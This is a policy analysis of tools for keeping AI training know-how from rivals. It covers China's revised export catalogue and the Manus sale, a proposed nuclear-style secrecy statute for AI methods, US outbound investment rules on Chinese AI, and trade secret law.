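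The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. A new open-source release still counts as an export, but the ministry promises an automatic licence, so a company could publish almost as soon as it files. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the limit of 2 trillion parameters. Rong expects the open versions of both to avoid any real restriction. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit, but Rong expects it to be restricted because Baidu has not released it.

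Rong may be reading the exemption too generously. It covers only technology that has become public, and a lab that releases a model's weights does not necessarily publish its training method. If Alibaba sold Qwen's unpublished training recipe to a foreign company, it would struggle to argue that the recipe was already in the public domain. On this reading, Chinese labs could continue to give their models away but would need a licence to sell unpublished training methods abroad.

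### The registration rule

One part of the October notice took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone who exports a technology on the draft list must first register with the commerce ministry. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the ownership or control of a foreign party. It also applies to transfers already under way on 16 October. The company must state the recipient, the destination country, the technology's intended use and its expected price. The ministry can extend the duty to other cases by notice.

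The notice mentions registration but not approval. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that the ministry wants to understand export demand and guard against risks. American officials lack this information because most AI techniques need no export licence.

Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026) reported a week later that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing deals. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, so it had reason to pick reassuring examples. Two lawyers who took part in consultations on the draft told it that officials had adjusted some AI entries over several months to keep up with the industry and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. They added that companies still needed clearer guidance on how to comply. The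 exclusion of programming interfaces is consistent with their account, since officials had been discussing limits on overseas access in July.

Public comment closed on 15 November. The ministries gave no date for the final catalogue, so the registration rule has no fixed end.

### Manus and the start-ups that moved abroad

Registration on a change of control looks like a response to the case of Manus, a start-up whose AI agent became famous in the spring of 2025. Its founders had developed the agent in China. That summer, according to Rong, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

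Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. The commerce ministry said it would check whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment. In April 2026 Beijing instead used its power to review foreign investments for security risks. The office responsible, which belongs to China's main planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to unwind it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again.

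Critics in China saw the move to Singapore as a way to disguise a Chinese company before selling it. The Fudan Development Institute, a think tank in Shanghai, compared it to taking a bath before going abroad. Rong argues that the case pushed Beijing to write clearer rules, with new outbound investment regulations governing what companies do from 1 July and the revised catalogue specifying which technologies matter. If Manus made the same move today with an agent above the draft's thresholds, it would have to register when it transferred the technology to a Singapore company, months before any American buyer appeared.

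Beijing's order reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, even though Manus had already left China. The company's core engineers had been in Singapore for months before Meta made its offer, and they took with them whatever they had learned in China. Nothing in Rong's account suggests that the order brought them back or prevented them from working for someone else.

### Leverage or containment?

In TikTok's case, Beijing used the catalogue mainly as leverage. It listed recommendation technology during a forced sale, withheld consent during a tariff dispute, and gave it after reaching a broader understanding with Washington. If Beijing had wanted to keep the technique inside China under all circumstances, it would have had little reason to allow a licence. It used its dual-use controls similarly in November 2025, when, according to Chambers, it suspended several export control announcements after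 trade talks with Washington.

Some evidence suggests that the catalogue is more than a bargaining chip. ByteDance kept ownership of its algorithm for more than five years under heavy American pressure, and might not have done so without the catalogue. Cui Fan, the professor who had advised ByteDance to consider suspending its talks in 2020, told the Global Times in October 2026 that regular updates keep China's best technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. The catalogue also lists silkworm breeding and acupuncture points, which a government that wanted only a bargaining chip would have little reason to include.

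China's export-control catalogue protected ByteDance's code and the company's right to decide who used it, but competitors outside China worked out much of the technique. Meta launched Reels, its own feed of short recommended videos, in the United States in the same month that Beijing listed the technology, and YouTube soon followed with Shorts. Both companies had their own recommendation engineers and could study TikTok from the outside. In 2022 ByteDance's engineers also published a paper on Monolith, a recommendation system that learns from users' behaviour in real time.

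The 2026 draft might keep more knowledge in China, particularly in cluster engineering, where outsiders cannot learn much by using the finished product. But it still relies on companies to report a sale, a licence or a change of owner. None of the three situations that trigger registration covers an engineer who leaves a Chinese lab for a job in Singapore or California, and neither the TikTok case nor the Manus case has tested whether Beijing could stop such an engineer from using what they know.

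## The case for making AI research secret by statute

Export controls apply when knowledge passes to a foreign person or country. A secrecy statute would also stop one American researcher from sharing it with another, unless both had permission to have it. The United States already has such a law for nuclear energy, and people who want one for AI usually start from that precedent.

### How nuclear information becomes secret

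After the Second World War, Congress had to decide how much wartime secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. A witness told senators that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion" (Quist, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, 2002). News of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada then pushed Congress to tighten control and drop the distinction.

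The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created a category called Restricted Data. Since a revision in 1954, the category has taken in all data on:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Any information that fits this definition is secret from the start, and the government's only real power is to release it.

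There is one exception, which could be useful for AI. Researchers may work openly on new ways of separating uranium isotopes, other than gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, until a method shows reasonable potential to produce practical quantities. Quist says such information becomes classified at "adolescence".

The Atomic Energy Act allows a private researcher to discover Restricted Data but not to communicate it to unauthorised people. An inventor without a clearance could therefore lose the right to possess their own discovery. The Energy Department softened this in 1998. Its rules now require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally, and in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data before the government treats it as secret. The first such decision came in June 2001 and concerned SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

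The 1954 Act requires the government to keep reviewing Restricted Data and to release whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The stricter 1946 test allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect security. Congress relaxed it because companies wanted to build reactors. From 1955 they could get permits to use Restricted Data in their business, and employees who needed only the less sensitive material could hold an "L" clearance, a lower grade than "Q".

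Officials later concluded that they had released too much, especially after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict some weapon design information that it had already declassified. But information that officials had only moved to a less protected category of secrets still could not return to Restricted Data. In 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress to change this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*, and Congress later amended the Act to allow such returns for weapon design information.

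### A law that works mainly by threat

Anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe the data will be used to do so, risks a fine and prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who "is about to" break the law.

The government has seldom needed to compel publishers or companies to keep nuclear research secret. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on uranium centrifuges, and they did.

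Quist counts only one lawsuit against a private party that refused, the 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine. The House Committee on Government Operations reported in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that the Energy Department had told Congress of a second lawsuit, against a student publisher in Berkeley. The government won court orders in both cases, but someone else then published the information.

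Criminal prosecutions are rare too. Mark and Scher explain that a public trial can force the government to reveal more of what it is trying to protect, so officials often prefer administrative penalties. When prosecutors do bring charges, they tend to use other laws. Ben-Ami Kadish, for example, was arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel. He had shared Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage.

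At a hearing in 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, a lawyer for the Energy Department, whether the threat of using the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true". Threats work well on a magazine or company with a business to lose. They would probably work on a large AI lab, but less well on an engineer who posts training code anonymously.

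### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only when someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows applications to the defence agencies likely to be interested. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, as the office explained in the Federal Register (2025). While the order lasts, the inventor gets no patent and cannot reveal the invention.

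The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and withdrew 40. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most orders cover inventions developed with government support. The office imposed 76 orders on private inventors between 2020 and 2023, and none in 2024. For 2025, the video *Your patent sucks* gives 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new ones on private inventors, but it is a much weaker source than the Patent Office figures.

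The government has used the Act on cryptography. In April 1978 George Davida, a professor working in the field, received a secrecy order at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). But the Act would miss most AI techniques. As the House committee pointed out, an inventor can avoid the risk of an order by disclosing the invention without applying for a patent. An AI lab can also keep a training method to itself and never apply for one.

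### Where nuclear secrecy already reaches AI

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some of what AI models write. Zhang and Henderson, of Princeton University, argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. The government could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs.

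Whether the model itself is secret depends partly on how the developer releases it. If anyone can download the weights and extract nuclear secrets from them, Zhang and Henderson think the weights might be secret as soon as training puts the information in them. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can block the dangerous answers, perhaps only those answers are secret. A developer that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models might also find it hard to deny that it had "reason to believe" the information could do harm.

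The ATOMIC Act, a bill that Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced in July 2026 in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, would have the Energy Department's laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks, including whether they generate sensitive nuclear information. It would not make training methods secret either. Zhang and Henderson themselves doubt that restricting information is the right tool once ordinary people can use models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

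### The argument for an AI version

Mark and Scher make the most detailed case for a statute covering AI methods. They call classifying research a sound policy but don't specifically endorse making it a priority.

Mark and Scher observe that governments usually regulate a technology after a disaster. For example, the United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They fear that a society might not recover from its first disaster with an AI system more capable than people, so they argue that the government has to act beforehand. They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. In their view, controlling chips is not enough, and officials should also be able to classify a dangerous method before malicious actors learn it.

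Mark and Scher cite the nuclear record as evidence that secrecy can work. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, nine states have them, and there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group obtaining one. They concede that secrecy may have contributed indirectly, and the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium could explain much of the record.

Better evidence comes from 1940, when physicists in the United States, led by Leo Szilard, voluntarily held back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. But the lack of new papers also hinted that the American work had become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American nuclear scientists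 had stopped publishing, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb without delay.

People who want secrecy to keep methods from rivals would want a different statute from those who want it to prevent catastrophe. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) is mainly about the race with rivals. Its author has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but argues that labs working on potentially superintelligent systems should be treated as "strategic national assets". A secrecy law would suit the aim of staying ahead of rivals fairly well, because cleared engineers at American labs could keep using a classified method and the government could share it with allies by agreement, as the 1954 Act allows for nuclear data.

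Guarding against catastrophe would also require keeping the method from American start-ups and universities. Even then, secrecy would do little to stop a cleared lab from building a dangerous system itself, because classification only stops people from passing on a method. Mark and Scher would therefore combine secrecy with model licensing. Developers would need approval to release a model, and researchers would need the government to declassify sensitive findings before publishing them.

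The government's informal efforts in 2026 give both groups another argument. The NSA's private talks with AI labs about codebreaking research began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The agency also "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, according to VandeHei, whose article likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If officials will restrict private research anyway, a statute could at least give labs a written definition of what is restricted and a way to appeal.

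### What the statute would have to contain

A law that defined its subject as all data on how to train large models would also cover university textbooks. Congress could instead borrow the isotope rule and leave a new method unrestricted until tests show that it saves a specified amount of compute or gives models a dangerous ability. Labs would have to run those tests before publishing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the most careful definition of algorithmic insights available, but they leave organisations to decide which insights to protect by weighing each one's value and potential misuse against the cost of protecting it.

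**A deciding agency.** The Energy Department is one candidate to decide which AI research is secret, because it has run nuclear secrecy for decades. The NSA is another, because it leads the group that President Trump asked to arrange early government access to new models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The seniority of the person who decides also matters. The House committee found that defence agencies had delegated their power over invention secrecy far down the ranks, and it blamed the order against Davida on a subordinate's decision. Congress could require a cabinet secretary to decide on each private AI discovery, as the Energy Department now does for nuclear ones. That would discourage careless orders, but a rival lab might rediscover a technique before a busy secretary finished reviewing it.

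A lab could give most of its engineers the equivalent of an L clearance and reserve the higher grade for those who see a complete training pipeline. This would be harder on foreign researchers than export licences are, since the government normally gives clearances only to citizens. It would also slow the work. Szilard told senators in 1945 that rules against sharing information between teams had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could produce enough uranium for a bomb. Without those rules, he said, the United States would most likely have had the bomb before the invasion of Europe. Szilard, a critic of such rules, had reason to blame them, but Quist also concludes that they significantly delayed the wartime bomb project in at least one case.

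To allow secret research to be released, Congress could copy the "undue risk" test and the duty of continuous review. It would also need to set a short default expiry date for secrecy, because other labs may find the same technique within months. The Senate committee behind the 1946 Act accepted that other nations "can and will discover" nuclear secrets and thought that secrecy gave only temporary protection. But expiry dates help only if officials don't keep extending them. Invention secrecy orders, for example, last for a year, but agencies can renew them indefinitely.

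Inventors under a secrecy order can claim compensation for their losses, a right that the House committee called "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders, and the Defense Department had refused ten of them. The defence agencies argued that an inventor suffers no damage if the government was the only possible customer and did not use the invention. That argument would be hard to make against an AI company, which might have sold the method to other firms. However, the company could still use the method in its own products, so its loss would be smaller than that of an inventor who can sell nothing.

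Almost all of these measures need legislation from Congress. Officials can ask private labs to keep their research secret, but Mark and Scher find no existing authority to classify it. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration invoked for its AI rules, is no substitute for new legislation, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict access to knowledge.

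Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt the new agency from much of the usual rulemaking procedure. Two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a 60-day public comment period can take about eight months in total. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves in that time. Approval to collect information from the labs can take more than 200 days. The exemptions would let the agency keep pace with the field, but they would also remove the public's main chance to object before a rule took effect. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat enforcement as a prior restraint on speech, a constitutional problem that no exemption would settle.

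### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The Atomic Energy Act deals with a few materials and their uses, whereas the same AI training method can improve a hacking tool, a medical model and a customer service chatbot. The contrast was less obvious in 1946, when witnesses told Congress that the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy were inseparable. Congress restricted both. This was feasible because there was no civilian nuclear industry yet. Within eight years companies were pressing for access, and Congress loosened the law.

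The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) uses this second stage as the model for AI and praises the 1954 Act for opening nuclear technology to private business under a single federal regulator. AI already has a large commercial industry, so a statute as strict as the 1946 Act would face that pressure immediately. Supporters can reply that Congress would need to classify only a few methods, and that the 1955 permits let companies use secret information in their business.

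In 1946 nearly all American nuclear information came from government projects that were already secret, so declaring it secret from birth changed very little. In AI, private labs make many of the discoveries, and researchers have published much of the basic science. Still, nuclear secrecy later reached private research too, as the centrifuge companies and SILEX show. Advocates of an AI statute can add that frontier labs are few and already hide methods from their competitors, so the law would partly reinforce existing habits. Those habits are much weaker in universities, where people expect to publish.

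Advocates have the most trouble answering the objection that AI secrets are easier to copy and use than nuclear secrets. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work, but a reader would still have needed plutonium to build the bomb. Someone who obtains secret training code can copy it in seconds and start using it on whatever computers they have. Mark and Scher accept that this makes enforcement harder. They cite Jack Teixeira, who pleaded guilty after classified documents about the war in Ukraine circulated in Discord chat rooms in 2023.

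The advocates' best reply is that governments can limit AI by controlling chips, as they limit bombs by controlling plutonium, because they can look for the huge clusters that train the largest models. This reply is much weaker for methods applied after the main training run, which small groups can afford to use. People who worry about terrorists and reckless developers have the most reason to want those methods kept secret, but if one leaked, a shortage of chips would not limit the damage.

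## The case for restricting investment that carries know-how

An export rule that lists particular techniques can miss advice that contains no identifiable secret, and much of an investor's help is like this. A partner at a California venture capital firm who joins the board of a Chinese AI start-up might recommend a chief engineer, introduce customers, or warn the founders against a line of research that failed elsewhere. Supporters of investment rules would rather block the investment that creates the relationship.

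### What investors bring besides money

Venture capital firms profit only if the young companies they invest in grow, so they have good reason to help them. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) lists "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment, including managerial help, prestige, and access to recruits, markets and further funding. A board member who has run a technology company can hardly avoid giving technical advice as well, though the list does not include it.

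Some supporters think the money matters as much as the know-how. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". A lab can spend an investor's money on chips and salaries even if the investor gives no advice.

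Congress considered restricting investment abroad in 2018, when it strengthened the government's power to review foreign purchases of American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), lawmakers weakened or dropped the provisions on investment abroad, partly under pressure from business, and reformed export controls instead. The later outbound investment rules address the investment that Congress left out in 2018.

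### The rules in force since January 2025

In August 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, directing the Treasury Department to regulate American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau.

The rule bans some investments and requires investors to report others within 30 days of completing them. Treasury does not review deals one by one. For AI, how the rule treats an investment depends mainly on what the Chinese company's system is for and how many computational operations were used to train it. The last column shows a much stricter rule that Treasury proposed in October 2026.

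| What the Chinese company develops | Rule since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if mostly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
| Other AI trained with more than 10²³ operations | Report | Ban |
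| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Report | Ban |
| Most other AI | No restriction | Ban |

Under the current rule, a deal that an investor would otherwise only have to report is illegal if the Chinese company is on certain government blacklists. One is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

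The main exceptions are for investors who have little contact with the company. Americans may buy publicly traded shares. They may also put up to $2 million into an investment fund as a limited partner, who supplies money but does not run the fund. They may put in more if the fund promises not to use their money for covered deals. Investors lose these exceptions if they gain rights over the Chinese company beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders.

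Other gaps make less sense if the aim is to contain know-how. An American engineer who joins a Chinese lab may accept shares as pay, although the engineer probably knows far more about training models than most investors do. Banks may help a Chinese AI company sell shares to the public as long as they don't take a stake, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026). A consultant who advises a Chinese lab for a fee makes no investment.

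### A fund buys into a Chinese developer

Imagine that a San Francisco fund wants to pay $20 million for a tenth of an unlisted company in Hangzhou that trains language models. The current rule gives the fund no way to get clearance or even an advisory opinion from Treasury, as Nixon Peabody (2024), a law firm, points out. The fund has to answer these questions itself:

1. Does the rule apply to the buyer? It does, because the fund is an American entity. Buying through a foreign subsidiary would not get round the rule, since the fund must report its subsidiaries' reportable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent banned ones.

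2. Is the developer Chinese? Its headquarters are in Hangzhou, so it is. If it had moved to Singapore, it would still count as Chinese if Chinese citizens or companies owned at least half of it.

3. Does the rule cover this kind of deal? It covers purchases of shares and loans that the lender can convert into shares. An ordinary loan would usually fall outside it.

4. What does the developer make? The fund asks for training records and learns that the largest model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The company sells it as a general chatbot. The model is above the reporting threshold and below the ban.

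5. Is the developer on a blacklist? The fund checks and finds that it isn't.

6. Does an exception apply? The company's shares are not publicly traded and the fund is buying them directly, so the main exceptions don't help.

7. Has the fund asked enough questions? Treasury will judge it by what it could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". The fund should seek written assurances about the model's training and uses, and treat evasive answers as a warning sign.

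The fund can buy the stake and report it afterwards. It must tell Treasury the price, its commercial reasons and any board seats it gained, but it need not say what advice it plans to give. By the time officials read the report, a partner may have been advising the founders for weeks.

The thresholds also weaken as training methods improve. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched next year by an equally capable model that takes about 7 × 10²⁴. Investment in the developer of such a model would then be reportable instead of banned.

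Investors have reported fewer deals than the US Treasury estimated. In 2024 it estimated that the rule might cover up to 318 transactions a year. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. The estimate was a deliberate upper limit, and some investors may have stopped investing in China. Others may not have reported their deals, and Treasury says it has been watching deals that investors did not disclose.

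Treasury imposed the first penalty under its outbound investment rules in July 2026 and announced it in October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). It fined Amidi, the parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play, $200,000 for not reporting that a Chinese fund Amidi controlled had bought a stake of about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026)). Treasury did not need to prove that anyone had passed on know-how. This is a practical advantage of investment rules, because share purchases leave records that conversations often don't.

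### The 2025 statute and the proposed ban

A president can revoke an executive order, but since December 2025 the programme has also had a basis in statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which Congress passed as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Its provisions last seven years, extend the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and add supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors covered. The law firm Pillsbury notes that investors will also be able to ask Treasury for confidential, non-binding feedback on a deal, which would help the San Francisco fund.

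The Act left the technical details to Treasury, which published its proposal on 22 October 2026. The public has until 7 December to comment, and Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The 2025 rule stays in force in the meantime.

The proposal would drop the compute thresholds and ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system", as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains. The phrase is President Trump's preferred name for AI and does not limit the ban to systems that outperform people. Rhodium Group, in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including factory robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The Hangzhou purchase would become illegal, but Treasury would still exempt investments of up to $50,000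 and many purely financial ones, such as purchases of listed shares.

In 2024, Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector but decided against it. It thought the economic cost would be much higher and did not want to restrict investment in commercial systems that posed no security risk. Rhodium Group attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which has made it hard to identify advanced models with a single measure.

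A flat ban fits the know-how argument better than the 2025 rule's thresholds. Young companies need an investor's advice most, but many of them have not yet trained a large model, so the rule allows many of the deals where advice matters most, though some must be reported. But a ban would also stop an American from investing in a Chinese company that makes harmless customer service software.

Treasury also wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to escape the rule by moving abroad. When the American firm Benchmark invested in Manus, the start-up whose sale Beijing later blocked, Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the investment because Manus had moved to Singapore. The proposal would count a company as Chinese if its main business activities were in China, wherever its headquarters were. It would also cover companies that a Chinese person could direct by contract or other means,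 even if that person owned less than half the shares.

### Did American investors transfer know-how?

The most detailed evidence comes from an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP into five American venture investors: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden International. *The CCP's Investors* (2024) found that they had put at least $3 billion into Chinese companies that the committee linked to the military, human rights abuses or Beijing's semiconductor ambitions. AI companies received more than $1.9 billion of this, and over half of that came from Sequoia's investment in ByteDance.

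The committee also found that the investors gave companies plenty of help beyond money. Walden said it often helped companies find staff and other investors. Its founder, Lip-Bu Tan, had run Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, and sat on the boards of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the equipment maker AMEC. Tan said he had advised AMEC on strategy and team building and introduced it to partners. Chinese-language descriptions of Walden say it "assists in technology transfer". GGV ran a finance-focused training programme with Tsinghua University, and one of its partners described himself as "a part time therapist" to founders facing decisions such as lay-offs.

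Most of this is business advice, and the strongest examples concern semiconductors. The committee's chapter on intangible support gives no case of an investor teaching a Chinese lab how to train a model. Some of its evidence comes from investors' own descriptions of their services, and venture firms have an incentive to exaggerate how useful they are.

CSET found that 167 American investors took part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, 17% of the total. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised. CSET could not tell how much of the $40.2 billion came from the Americans rather than from others in the same deals, though KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* reported the whole sum as American money. Of the American investments, 91% came at the venture capital stage, when mentoring and introductions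 tend to be most useful, but CSET did not measure what the companies learned.

Two economic studies found that investors learn from the companies they back. Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2020) studied foreign corporations that invested in American start-ups and found evidence that knowledge flowed to the investors. Their results support screening foreign investment in American AI labs, which the government already does in some cases. Qiu's *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers* examined American investments in foreign start-ups. After a start-up's first deal with an American venture firm, American companies and other entities became 18% more likely to cite its existing patents. Citations from other countries did not change.

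Qiu's finding suggests that venture firms carry technical knowledge across borders, as supporters of a ban argue, but also that the United States gains some of that knowledge and would lose a source of information about Chinese AI if it banned such investment. The study is not specific to China or AI, and it uses patents, which are public, so it can't show whether investors pass on secret training methods in either direction.

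### Could Chinese companies replace the money and advice?

Chinese AI companies have other sources of money. Chinese investors alone made 92% of the investments in CSET's data that had no American participant. *Coming to the Rescue*, a study of venture funding during the US–China trade war, found that Chinese government funds kept investing when trade shocks hit and gave more follow-on funding to technology start-ups exposed to those shocks. Treasury accepts that investors from other countries, including some that are not American allies, may replace American investors.

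Emily Weinstein, who co-wrote the CSET study, told KrASIA that Chinese AI companies "are going to find the money regardless". She thought the name of a well-known American backer mattered more. Such a name can help a company attract customers and other investors, but it doesn't give the company the know-how to train a model.

Experienced advice is harder to replace than money, though American investors have already helped build a source of it in China. Sequoia announced a split in 2023, and its Chinese business became a separate company, HongShan. The House committee expected the split to reduce the flow of American expertise, but HongShan's partners can still pass on what they learned over nearly two decades with Sequoia. A ban would do more to stop Chinese founders from getting newer American experience, such as lessons from recent AI start-ups.

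The case for a ban is stronger if other rich countries adopt one too. The COINS Act directs the administration to encourage this, and Rhodium Group expects Washington to use trade deals to press for such bans. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, but the recommendation did not restrict any deals.

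## The case for relying on trade secret law

Export licences, a secrecy statute and investment bans all depend on officials who can tell which methods or companies matter. Supporters of trade secret law would leave that judgement to the companies that develop the methods. A lab knows which of its techniques give it an advantage, and it could lose customers if a competitor gets them. In their view, the government's job is to punish theft and help companies defend themselves against foreign spies.

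### Who makes the argument

The clearest support comes from the software industry. Christopher Mohr is president of SIIA, the trade association that criticised the licences in the ENFORCE Act. In *Protecting Our Edge*, Mohr (2025) told a House subcommittee that "the existence of adequate legal protection is not the problem". He thought the problem was that the United States had no good way to make China respect that protection. He asked Congress to help small companies with cybersecurity and to reveal foreign funders of American patent lawsuits, who might use court demands for documents to extract secrets.

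John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at UCLA, gave the same hearing a reason to limit what AI companies must tell the government. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have required companies to report how they protected certain model weights. Villasenor (2025), in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, warned that hackers working for foreign states would immediately have targeted a database of those reports. Licence applications that described unpublished training methods would create a similar target.

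Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, titled one section of his testimony "The Futility of Export Restrictions". In *Protecting Our Edge*, he argued that Chinese firms get round export controls through intermediaries and foreign subsidiaries, and use open research to make up for what they cannot buy. Most of his evidence concerns chips, so it is of little help in judging how well a licence for training methods would work. He also called export controls "an important tool" that the United States should combine with action against thieves. In extreme cases he would consider covert operations, including planting corrupted data to make stolen technology less useful, which would give the state a much larger role than Mohr proposed.

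### What an owner must prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court. Suppose a lab has worked out the best order in which to show a model its training data, and a competitor gets hold of it. The lab has to prove four things:

1. **Secrecy.** Other developers do not generally know the order and could not easily find it out by proper means.
2. **Value.** The order is worth money because competitors lack it. The computing costs it saves would be good evidence.
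3. **Reasonable protection.** The lab took sensible steps to keep the order secret, such as limiting access to the code and having staff sign confidentiality agreements.
4. **Wrongful taking.** Someone got the order by theft, bribery, deception or a breach of confidence, or used it knowing that someone else had.

The statute covers methods and techniques whether or not anyone has written them down. Protection begins as soon as the information qualifies, so a lab doesn't have to wait for an official to list each new version of its code. Mohr points out that the law can also protect "negative know-how", or knowledge of which approaches failed. A competitor could save months by learning that a promising design stops working at large scale, but an export control entry probably wouldn't mention it.

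The third requirement gives companies a legal reason to guard their methods, since a careless owner loses the right to sue. But the law requires only "reasonable" precautions, and a lab can meet that standard with measures that would stop a competitor but do little against a foreign intelligence service.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes the most serious cases of trade secret theft crimes. To prove ordinary trade secret theft, prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. To prove economic espionage, they must show that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organization or agent acting for it.

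### What the law leaves people free to do

The 2016 Act expressly permits independent discovery and reverse engineering. A second lab that finds the same data order through its own experiments may use, sell or publish it. Reverse engineering is less of a threat to training methods than to most software, because a chatbot's answers reveal little about how its developer trained it. Published weights can reveal more, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

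Trade secret law is poorly suited to distillation, because a rival that trains on a model's answers reproduces its abilities without copying code. The owner may have no better claim than breach of its terms of service. Toner (2026), a researcher at Georgetown's CSET and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation on American models. Jensen wants Congress to criminalize distillation that is intentional and breaks the provider's terms.

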